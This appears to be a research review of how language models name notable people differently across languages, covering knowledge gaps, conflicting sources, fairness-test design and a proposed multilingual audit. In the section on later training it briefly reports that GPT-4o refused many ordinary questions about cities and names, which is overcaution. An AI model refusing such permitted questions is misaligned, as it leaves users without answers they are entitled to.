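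Unequal amounts of text can't explain why a model names Popov more often in Russian than in Danish, but they can explain why someone is missing from every list. Models mostly haven't learned some facts in any language, such as the Nigerian statistics that Afolabi and colleagues tested. Asked in English, eight models answered about half of the questions correctly for the United States and Britain, but only a fifth of the same questions for Nigeria. In Yorùbá, a major Nigerian language, their accuracy on Nigeria fell to 11%, perhaps because Nigeria's official reports are mainly in English.

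However, statistics are an extreme case. Afolabi and colleagues tested models with English questions about all 54 African countries, and the best model scored 26% on statistics but 98% on politics and 96% on culture. A leading model that omits African politicians from a list has probably learned about many of them.

### Named works and famous names

Some people are much easier for models to recognise than others with similar achievements. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured recognition of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other subjects. They asked 36 models about each subject, giving its name and a short description, such as a person's job and field. A judge model counted the subject as recognised only if the answer included a specific, correct fact that the description didn't give away. The subject's NameRank score is the share of models that recognised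 it.

| Group | Average share of models that recognised a member |
|---|---|
| Winners of the Nobel Prize, Turing Award or Fields Medal | over 95% |
| Named machine-learning methods | 92% |
| Inventors of named methods | 65% |
| Authors of prize-winning papers | 53% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Authors listed on GPT-5's safety report | 9% |

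Invented people scored almost zero, so models weren't getting credit for guesses. Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people through named works and methods, not through credentials. Articles repeat the name of a popular tool for years, whereas a medal adds a line to a list of winners. The tool is often better known than its maker. For example, the search company Perplexity scored 89% and its founder, Aravind Srinivas, scored 75%.

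This explanation is plausible, but the data don't prove it. People who create well-known methods differ from olympiad medallists in many other ways, including age and the amount written about them. Nobel laureates might be recognisable because of their prize, their discoveries or both. Most of the subjects also come from technology and science, so the results may not apply to other fields, such as poetry.

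If the explanation holds for inventors, an official honour would help mainly when it leads people to write the inventor's name next to the invention. This would fit the weak link between a claimant's number of honours and their in-language advantage.

Recognition also varies with where a person works. Models recognised 64% of computer scientists at American universities, 33% of those in China and 26% of those in India. Li and Shi attribute the gap to the amount of English text about each country's researchers. Their comparison of countries doesn't adjust for citations, so part of the gap could reflect differences in the research. Within the United States, though, models recognised researchers at MIT and Berkeley more often than those with similar citation counts at two other Californian universities.

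### Knowing a person without naming them

Asking in Chinese hardly changed whom models recognised. Li and Shi repeated the test in Chinese for 240 of their subjects, and scores moved by no more than four points for any group except little-known medallists and fellows with Chinese names, where they moved by up to 14. An earlier scoring method had shown a clear advantage for Chinese questions about people with Chinese names, but it had rewarded longer answers.

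Recognizing a name is easier than recalling it, though, and models name Popov much more often in Russian. This suggests that language affects whether a model names a person more than whether it knows who they are. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different people, models and languages. A direct test would ask the same models "Who was Alexander Popov?" and "Who invented the radio?" in each language.

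*PolyFact* (2026), in its review of earlier research on the inner workings of models, describes two places where recall could fail in one language but not another. A model may fail to connect the words of the question to the concepts it uses in all languages, or it may find the right concept but fail to turn it into the right words for the answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested the connection with names. They gave 12 small open models 2,619 facts in 17 languages and asked them separately to translate the names involved. For each pair of languages, they calculated:

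consistency = facts correct in both languages ÷ facts correct in at least one

The better a model translated the subject of the question between two languages, the more consistent its answers were across them, with a correlation above 0.7 for nearly every model. Consistency was almost always lower than the model's ability to translate the answer. For example, a model that can't write Paulescu's name in Hindi can't name him in a Hindi answer about insulin, even if it can in another language.

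Liu and colleagues then added the English name of the subject to questions in other languages, which substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because only the question changed. But the method applies only to names in the question, so it can't be used for "Who invented the radio?", where the person's name is the answer. The largest model in the study had 13 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than a leading chatbot, so poor translation of names may be a smaller problem in the models most people use.

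### Do models think in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, examined four open models as they wrote in languages other than English. A model computes each word in a series of steps called layers. The researchers converted the unfinished result after each layer into a word, as if the computation had ended there. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones appeared at the end.

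The models went through English mostly for nouns and verbs, and much less for small grammatical words. The share of words also varied by model. In Mandarin, it was about 71% for Gemma 2 27B, compared with 41% for Aya 23, whose developer trained it on 23 languages.

Schut and colleagues also tested facts about capital cities. The models stored a fact in similar layers whichever language the question was in. When the researchers blended the internal states for "The capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch, the model still usually got the answer right.

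If models also used an English-like form to choose people, that would help explain why Shakespeare leads the list of writers in every language. It would not explain Popov's advantage in Russian, so the English-like form must retain some information from the Russian question.

It is also unclear whether these results apply to names. The method can't detect whether a word passes through English if the word is spelled the same in both languages, as most people's names are in languages that use the Latin alphabet. A test of names would have to use languages with other scripts, such as Russian or Hindi.

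Studies of accuracy disagree about which language works best:

- In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about Chinese culture in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on Indonesian culture in Indonesian.
- In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which included questions about national leaders, wars and monuments, English was usually the best language.

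Both used older models. The difference may come from the kind of fact involved. English reference works give the dates of wars and leaders for every country, while customs and local celebrities may appear mainly in local texts. If so, asking in Russian helps models name Popov because Russian texts about radio often mention him, though the size of his Wikipedia articles explains little of the effect.

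### A stated country is a stronger cue than a language

Models can often produce the local answer but do so only when the prompt names the country. Veselovsky and colleagues measured this with questions that offered two answers, one American and one local. For example, a question in Russian might be whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". They compared questions in the local language that didn't mention a country with English questions that included a sentence such as "I live in Russia".

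The English questions that named a country produced more local answers for most models and languages. The gap averaged 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 points for the much larger 70B version. It reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, although its developer built it for many languages.

Language alone was a weak cue for Gemma 2 9B. When only the prompt's language indicated the country, the model chose the local answer 55% of the time for Russia and 56% for Turkey, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the prompt stated the country, the figures rose to 86% and 91%.

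The gap shrank greatly when the researchers put even one local word, such as the name of a local dish, city, currency or object, in front of the question. An audit of notable people could therefore include a location cue by accident, for instance by mentioning roubles in a question about business leaders.

The results also fit the study of scholar recommendations, in which the stated country shaped the lists and the language had little effect. They fit the inventor study less well, because asking in Russian made a large difference for Popov even though none of the questions stated a country. Perhaps language has more effect when a model writes freely and can mention several people than when it must choose one of two answers.

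Stating the country made the models' stories more similar to each other and, according to a judge model's ratings, more stereotyped. If the same happens when people ask for role models, adding "I live in Mexico" might lead models to name Frida Kahlo every time instead of lesser-known Mexicans. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Veselovsky and colleagues also made answers more local without mentioning a country in the question. They recorded how the model's internal activity changed when a prompt did mention one, averaged that change over many prompts, and added the average to the model's activity while it answered other questions. An average taken only from other countries raised Gemma's share of local answers for Russia from 55% to 69%. The model therefore seems to have a general way of adapting its answers to a place, which the language of the question activates only weakly.

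### Which account wins when sources differ

Sources in different languages don't always agree, and a model has to favour one of them or report the disagreement. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models on 155 topics, including historical events and important figures from 12 countries. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their measure of epistemic diversity, the variety of claims a model makes about the world, is:

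diversity = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

Here p(i) is the share of claims in group i. If a model made 100 different claims equally often, its diversity would be 100. If a few of those claims dominated, its diversity would be lower.

For eight countries, the researchers matched the claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models covered a significantly wider range of the claims in English Wikipedia for five countries, and they didn't cover significantly more of the local edition for any country.

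All the questions were in English, so the results don't show whose account someone asking in Russian or Japanese would get. The researchers also chose only topics with a reasonably good English article, which may favour the English edition. The results are still decent evidence that English-speaking users mostly get the English-language version of another country's history.

Giving models web pages to read made their answers more varied, and the increase was larger for topics about the United States than for those about most other countries. The researchers had searched from the United States, and variety increased more for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). A chatbot with web search could therefore widen the gap between countries if it searches mainly in English.

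Two experiments from 2026 gave models conflicting texts and changed the language of the question. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali with the English articles on the same subjects. They asked each model only about facts from after its training, and only questions it couldn't already answer, so it had to rely on the articles.

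When only the non-English article contained the fact, commercial models such as GPT-5.5 found it about equally often whether the question was in that language or in English. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. When the researchers edited the English article to contradict the non-English one, for instance by changing a name or a date, the models strongly tended to follow the article in the language of the question. A user asking in Korean and a user asking in English could therefore get different answers from the same two articles.

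Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, found a weaker effect. They hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles in two languages. For example, one sentence might give the singer of an invented band as John Delcroft, and the other as John Ashwren. They then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again. If the model's choice changed, language had probably determined it.

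For each pair of languages, this happened in fewer than 10% of comparisons. Something else usually determined the answer, possibly the surnames, since models choose some made-up names more often than others. Ki and colleagues gave models just two articles, which may have made each article's language more noticeable.

Where language did matter, the 12 models usually passed over the Russian sentence. GPT-5 mini had the most such cases for any pair, choosing the English sentence over the Russian one 93 times and the reverse only 4 times. Many models also tended to choose the sentence in the language of the question, and GPT-5 nano chose the Russian sentence almost only when asked in Russian. If training text has a similar effect, this might help explain why Popov has the largest in-language advantage, though choosing between two sentences in a prompt is very different from learning from millions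 of pages.

The models almost never reported the contradiction. With about 25,000 words of text, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in 2,385 of 2,400 cases. The question asked for only the full name, which discourages caveats, but most contradictions still went unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction in a smaller test. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting, so a model that reasons for longer might do better. In the study of disputed inventions, by contrast, models usually mentioned a rival. Those disputes are well known, and many texts describe both sides.

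### What later training may add

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and give answers that people like. This could change which people it names without changing the facts it stores. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall a larger share of them, and suggest that later training is a better way to improve recall.

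A few results hint that training beyond text prediction affects which names a model gives. In the 2023 test of celebrity lists, ChatGPT's answers were less local than those of the older text-davinci-003. ChatGPT's extra training in conversation may be the reason, but the two models could differ in other ways. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o declined 64% of Veselovsky and colleagues' questions about cities and 32% of those about names. This looks like learned caution, since training only to predict text wouldn't teach a model to refuse.

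Among GPTKB entries with a recorded gender, there are 1.16 female entries for every male one. The ratio for Wikidata is about 0.2 according to Ghosh and colleagues, or 0.4 based on Kronk's newer figures. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that OpenAI deliberately trained the model to mention women more. However, only about 22% of the people in GPTKB have a recorded gender. If the model outputs gender more often for women, the ratio would be high even if most of the people in GPTKB are men. The women also come disproportionately from English-speaking countries, so any such training may have had less effect elsewhere.

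Extra training can change which source a model follows. Ki and colleagues reduced models' preference for sources in the language of the question by up to 61.5% with a short round of training on conflicting articles. But training in a language doesn't necessarily add knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues tested N-ATLaS, a small model trained on about 200,000 examples in Igbo. It correctly answered only 6% of questions about Nigerian statistics in Igbo, compared with 15% in English.

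Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot makes its lists of people more alike across languages. Developers of open models such as Llama often publish both versions, so researchers could test this simply by asking each one for inventors or poets in several languages. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models such as GPT-5.5 because only the finished version is available.

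### Experiments that would separate the causes

The causes predict different results, and Popov would make a good test case for most of them.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned too little about the person | It can't describe him in any language, even when given his name | Ask who Popov was in each language |
| The model has trouble writing the name in some languages | His naming rate depends on the language of the answer | Keep the question in one language and vary the answer |
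| Russian words bring up what Russian texts say | His naming rate depends on the language of the question | Vary the question and keep the answer in English |
| The model treats Russian as a clue to where the user lives | A stated country overrides the language | Ask in Russian but say that the user lives elsewhere |
| Later training favours certain names | The chatbot and the original model name different people | Compare both versions of an open model |

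The most useful first step is probably to vary the language of the question while keeping the answer in English. If Popov's advantage then disappeared, it would have come from writing in Russian, and if all of it remained, from reading Russian. The two earlier experiments of this kind tested other questions and gave different results.

That experiment can't show why the question's language matters, because Russian could bring up Russian texts or suggest a Russian user. Stating the user's country in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If adding "I live in Chile" in Russian removed most of Popov's advantage, the model would seem to have used the language as a clue to the user's location. If Popov stayed just as prominent, the link between Russian words and Russian texts would be the better explanation. The country should have no claimant of its own, since mentioning Brazil,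 for example, might bring up Landell de Moura.

Answer length could distort the results. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tested five models on English and Norwegian questions, with answers in each language. When the question was in English, English answers were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones. When it was in Norwegian, the published estimates imply that Norwegian answers were about 76 words longer. Models wrote more when the question and answer languages matched, which gives them more room to mention a lesser-known inventor. Asking for a fixed number of names would reduce this problem.

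Reasoning models may work through a Russian question in English before answering in Russian, so researchers also need to control the language of the reasoning. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) instructs models to think in one language and answer in another. The same instruction could show whether Popov keeps his advantage when the model thinks in English, if researchers can read the reasoning to check that the model followed the instruction.

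The effect of the amount of text is harder to test because famous people have more written about them in every language. *ECLeKTic* (2025) partly solves this by taking its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. A model that answers correctly in another language has probably transferred the knowledge. A similar test could describe the achievements of people who have an article in only one language and ask the model to name them, though news reports or books in other languages may also mention them.

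The most direct test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, but leave out the Russian pages that credit Popov with the radio for one of them. If only the copy trained on those pages named him more often in Russian than in other languages, the pages would be the cause. Leading models are trained on far more text and may transfer more between languages, so the effect could be quite different in size for them.

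## What fairness tests of multilingual systems need to check

A fairness test compares a model's answers with a standard, and people disagree about what that standard should be. Some want the same answer in every language, some want answers that suit the user's culture, and others accept differences as long as the model's output makes them clear to the user.

### Three goals

The case for giving every user the same answer is strongest for plain facts, such as that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space. Identical answers are also the easiest goal to test, because researchers can compare answers without judging which is best. But answers should differ when the right one depends on who is asking. The answer to "Who was our first prime minister?" should be Jawaharlal Nehru for a user in India and Robert Walpole for one in Britain.

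Supporters of culturally adapted answers can argue that a single worldwide answer is rarely neutral. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT's celebrity lists were mostly American in almost every language. But a model that adapts its answers usually has to guess the user's culture. Many people in Latvia and Kazakhstan speak Russian as their first language, and they may not want a Russian view of their own history. Local opinion can also be a poor standard. If most people in a country think of engineers as men, a model that matches them will write about male engineers. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model would reproduce patterns that the population may be trying to change.

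Telling users about the differences lets them choose. Google Translate does something similar with the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't indicate gender, by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This seems the best goal for disputed inventions, where an answer can name the rival claimants, but it fails when the person harmed isn't the user. If an employer uses a model to assess job applicants and it marks some down because of their names, telling the employer that results vary by language doesn't help the applicants.

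Since no single goal suits every question, researchers need to decide which one applies to each question before they look at the answers.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Most fairness tests assume that equal treatment is always right. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating every group alike. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for a distinction between groups. For example, a shop that bans headwear might have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. They used two scores:

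difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike)

A model that drew a distinction every time, and drew it correctly wherever a real one existed, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might then say neither sex was. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

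*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often recognise the relevant differences, but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Splitting the task into two steps improved the results of ten models on four benchmarks.

Wang, Phan and colleagues' benchmarks don't involve naming notable people, and half of them explicitly concern the United States, but their pairing of questions is worth copying. A test about notable people needs some questions with the same answer for every user, such as "Who was the first woman in space?", and some whose answer depends on the user's country, such as "Who was our first prime minister?" With only the first kind, a model that never adapts to the user would get full marks, and with only the second, so would a model that always adapts.

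The researchers also left out questions, such as "Name three great scientists," that don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A list of three men might reflect whom history books celebrate but still be a bad answer for a school poster. Tests that ask models to name notable people can hardly avoid such questions, so their designers have to say which standard they are using.

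### What English-only tests miss

Testing a model in English can give a misleading picture of how it behaves in another language. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 only a person's name and asked them either to predict the person's score in a mathematics competition or to rate the person's authenticity. They combined 100 first names with 50 surnames for each of nine ethnic groups, making 45,000 full names.

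The researchers asked in English with the names in Latin letters, in Chinese with the names in Latin letters or Chinese characters, and in Thai with the names in Latin letters or Thai script. These five combinations, each tested with two models and two tasks, gave 20 sets of 45,000 answers, or 900,000 answers in total. The researchers then ranked the nine groups in each set.

For GPT-4o-mini's mathematics predictions, the script of the name mattered more than the language of the question. The rankings for names in Latin letters were almost the same in all three languages, with an average correlation of 0.94. The rankings for names in Chinese and Thai script were also very similar to each other (0.97), but their correlation with the Latin-letter rankings averaged only 0.66. When the question was in Thai, Chinese names ranked first if written in Latin letters and sixth if written in Thai script.

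Authenticity ratings changed even more. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last of the nine groups in English and first in Thai. DeepSeek's mathematics rankings hardly changed, with Chinese names first in every condition and all correlations at 0.90 or above. An English-only test would have described DeepSeek's mathematics predictions fairly well but missed most of the changes in GPT-4o-mini's results.

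The average correlation of 0.66 for mathematics means the rankings were partly reshuffled, not reversed, although the paper's abstract mentions rankings that are "inversely correlated". Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between groups, so a small change in a group's score could move it down several places. The 5,000 names in each group are less varied than that number suggests, because they are built from only 100 first names and 50 surnames. "Authenticity" is also a strange quality to judge from a name. The Thai word might suggest something closer to "genuinely Thai", which would help explain the jump from last to first.

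The experiment tests how models judge strangers, so it gives little evidence about whom they would name as a great inventor. But it suggests that models may answer "Popov or Marconi?" differently in Hindi if the names are in Latin letters instead of Hindi script. Researchers should write names as local users normally would and publish the exact spelling.

### What direct questions miss

Kazemi and colleagues found that models can correctly describe a country's gender patterns when asked, but depart from them when writing. They surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1. They also asked the models to write scripts and other media about, for example, an Indian doctor, without specifying the person's gender.

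The direct answers of the five general-purpose models matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. The scripts leaned towards men, especially in some local languages.

| Country and language | Male share, direct answers | Male share, generated media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
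| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |

The shift was clear in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but it wasn't statistically significant in Hausa or in English outside the United States. Someone who tested only in English would have found little to worry about in India.

The percentages are converted from a five-point scale, so they are only roughly comparable. A direct answer of "most often men" counts as 75% male, and a script in which nobody's gender is clear counts as 50%. The English scripts also score 51.3% for all four nationalities, which suggests that the analysis used the same scripts, or their average, for each country. If so, the table can't show whether adding "Indian" or "Kenyan" to an English request made any difference.

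Some of the differences between languages may come from the prompts. The published Hindi example uses masculine verb forms because the Hindi word for "person" is grammatically masculine. Grammatical gender can't be the whole explanation, since the shift was almost as large in Yoruba, which has no grammatical gender. The request in the Hausa example is for several doctors, while the others are for one.

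Instructions didn't reliably solve the problem. They improved one measure but made another worse, as requests for more diverse lists of scholars did. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced representation, most models overrepresented women, and the correlation between GPT-5.1's scripts and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22.

The characters in these scripts are invented, but a similar gap could affect real people. A model might name several women when asked in Hindi for great Indian scientists, then write a Hindi school play about great scientists in which every character is a man. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a list of direct questions wouldn't reveal it.

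### How a nationality changes the portrayal

A nationality cue can also affect how a model portrays people. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched 500,000 short stories by five older models for characters from countries other than the United States. The prompts described the main character as American (e.g. "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need"). Half of the prompts gave one character more power or knowledge than the other. In the resulting stories, the foreign character had the weaker role 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

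Much of this ratio comes from the prompts. They had already made the doctor American, so a doctor of another nationality would have to be something like an Italian American.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether models favour whichever nationality the prompt mentions. They gave the stronger role to people from each of 195 countries, as in "a star student from Iran who mentors a struggling student". For each country, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 30 stories for each of 50 prompts, or 292,500 stories in all.

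A character of another nationality had the weaker role in 21 of the 1,500 stories about people from the United States (1.4%), but in only 151 of the 291,000 stories about people from the other 194 countries (0.05%). If the model were merely echoing the prompt, Iranian students would have helped struggling foreigners about as often as American students did.

This is some evidence against simple echoing, but it comes from 21 stories by one model. A more innocent explanation is that the United States has many immigrants, so a foreign patient or classmate is more likely there than in most countries.

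Leaving out the 250,000 older stories that had no difference in power, the rate for American prompts fell by more than half, from 3.6% in the older stories to 1.4% in the new ones. The newer model, or the change from "American" to "from the United States", caused the drop. The researchers argue that switching models made little difference, but they compare the 1.4% with an older rate of 1.8%, which includes those 250,000 stories.

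Putting people from poorer countries in the stronger role didn't remove every difference. Stories about members of the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly developing countries, typically had phrases like "mango tree" and "bustling market", while "final exam" and "clear explanations" were typical of stories about other countries. A model could name the right Kenyan scientists but write mainly about their childhood poverty, while describing American scientists by their discoveries. A test that only counts names would miss this, so someone also needs to read the descriptions.

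All the prompts were in English, so it is unknown whether a request in Swahili would produce the same stories about Kenyans.

### What official tests cover

No official multilingual exercise from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested which notable people models name. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested two open models in ten languages. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The privacy questions are the most relevant, but they test whether a model reveals private information, not whom it credits with an achievement.

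The institutes' next exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents in English and eight other languages. It covered leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cybersecurity. South Korea's AI safety institute, Korea AISI, had listed multicultural harm and bias among the candidate topics.

An exercise run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, came closer. According to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries tried to bring out cultural stereotypes in four models. Of the 1,335 successful attempts, 69.4% were in regional languages and the rest in English. The figures leave out unsuccessful attempts, and some experts were probably more inventive in their own language, so the split doesn't show that models failed more than twice as often in regional languages. The stereotypes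 were about groups, such as women or people from a certain region, not individuals. IMDA's 2026 challenge tested for data leaks instead.

More multilingual testing may be coming. At a February 2026 summit in New Delhi, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments that include "multilingual and contextual evaluations", Outlook Business reported in *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. In July, the network of institutes behind the joint exercises completed its first guidance on good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Either effort could easily include a test of which notable people models name.

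### A small test

A useful test could be fairly cheap. The design below uses English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi, and has two parts.

One part asks who gets credit for the radio, the aeroplane and insulin, and who was the first woman in space. Each question is asked both openly and as a choice between two names, with the names in both orders. The user either gives no location or says they live in Russia, Brazil or Chile, which has no claimant. No question mentions a nationality, because "Which Russian invented the radio?" would give the answer away.

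In the other part, researchers ask for three great inventors, poets or role models. They either specify no nationality or ask for Russians, Brazilians or Chileans, and they combine each version with all four location options. They ask for a list in half of the prompts and for a short script for a school video about three such people in the other half.

| | Disputes and facts | Lists of people |
|---|---|---|
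| Topics | 4 | 3 |
| Prompt languages | 4 | 4 |
| Location options | 4 | 4 |
| Nationality options | 1 | 4 |
| Forms | 3 | 2 |
| Wordings of each | 2 | 2 |
| Different prompts | 384 | 768 |
| Answers with five repeats | 1,920 | 3,840 |

That comes to 5,760 answers per model. The total for three models is 17,280, less than a quarter of the number in Guey and colleagues' study of inventors.

Varying the location and the language separately would distinguish their effects. The insulin question works as a control because Paulescu's associated language is Romanian, not Russian. If models also name him more often when asked in Russian, Russian answers may simply mention more people.

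Researchers should write down what would count as a good result before running the test. One reasonable set of choices is:

| Question | Goal | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | Same answer | Tereshkova in every language, wherever the user lives |
| Radio, aeroplane, insulin | Differences with disclosure | The main rivals appear in every language, in any order |
| Three great poets | Answers suited to the user | More local poets when the user states a country, in any language |
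| Three great Brazilian poets | Same answer | Similar names in every language |

Someone else might want the same three poets for everyone, and could apply that standard to the same data.

Native speakers need to check the prompts, ideally people who didn't translate them. Native speakers translated Kazemi and colleagues' prompts, but the Yoruba version still mixed up cooks and police officers. Vij and colleagues concluded that prompts need to be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally. Heavy adaptation would be risky in this test, though, because any local reference could act as a location cue.

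A judge model can mark which people each answer names, but native speakers should also label a random sample of perhaps 200 answers per language without seeing the model's labels. If the two sets of labels matched 95% of the time, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Testing whether the judge detects erasure requires an extra sample, because at the 4.6% rate in the inventor study, 200 answers would contain only about nine cases.

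The published results should include each person's naming rate in each language as well as the averages, because an average can hide a large effect on one person, such as Popov. Open and two-name questions need separate figures, because naming a rival in the question makes erasure less likely. Any claim that a group is under-represented should state the reference population.

This version could detect only large effects. When the open question about the radio mentions no location, three models would give 30 answers in Russian and 90 in the other languages. If the naming rates were 85% and 48%, as they were for Popov overall, the margin of error on the 37-point gap would be at least 16 points either way. The test would probably miss a 5-point difference for any one person.

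Researchers with a larger budget should add questions and wordings before they add repeats. More languages, such as Arabic or Swahili, would help too.
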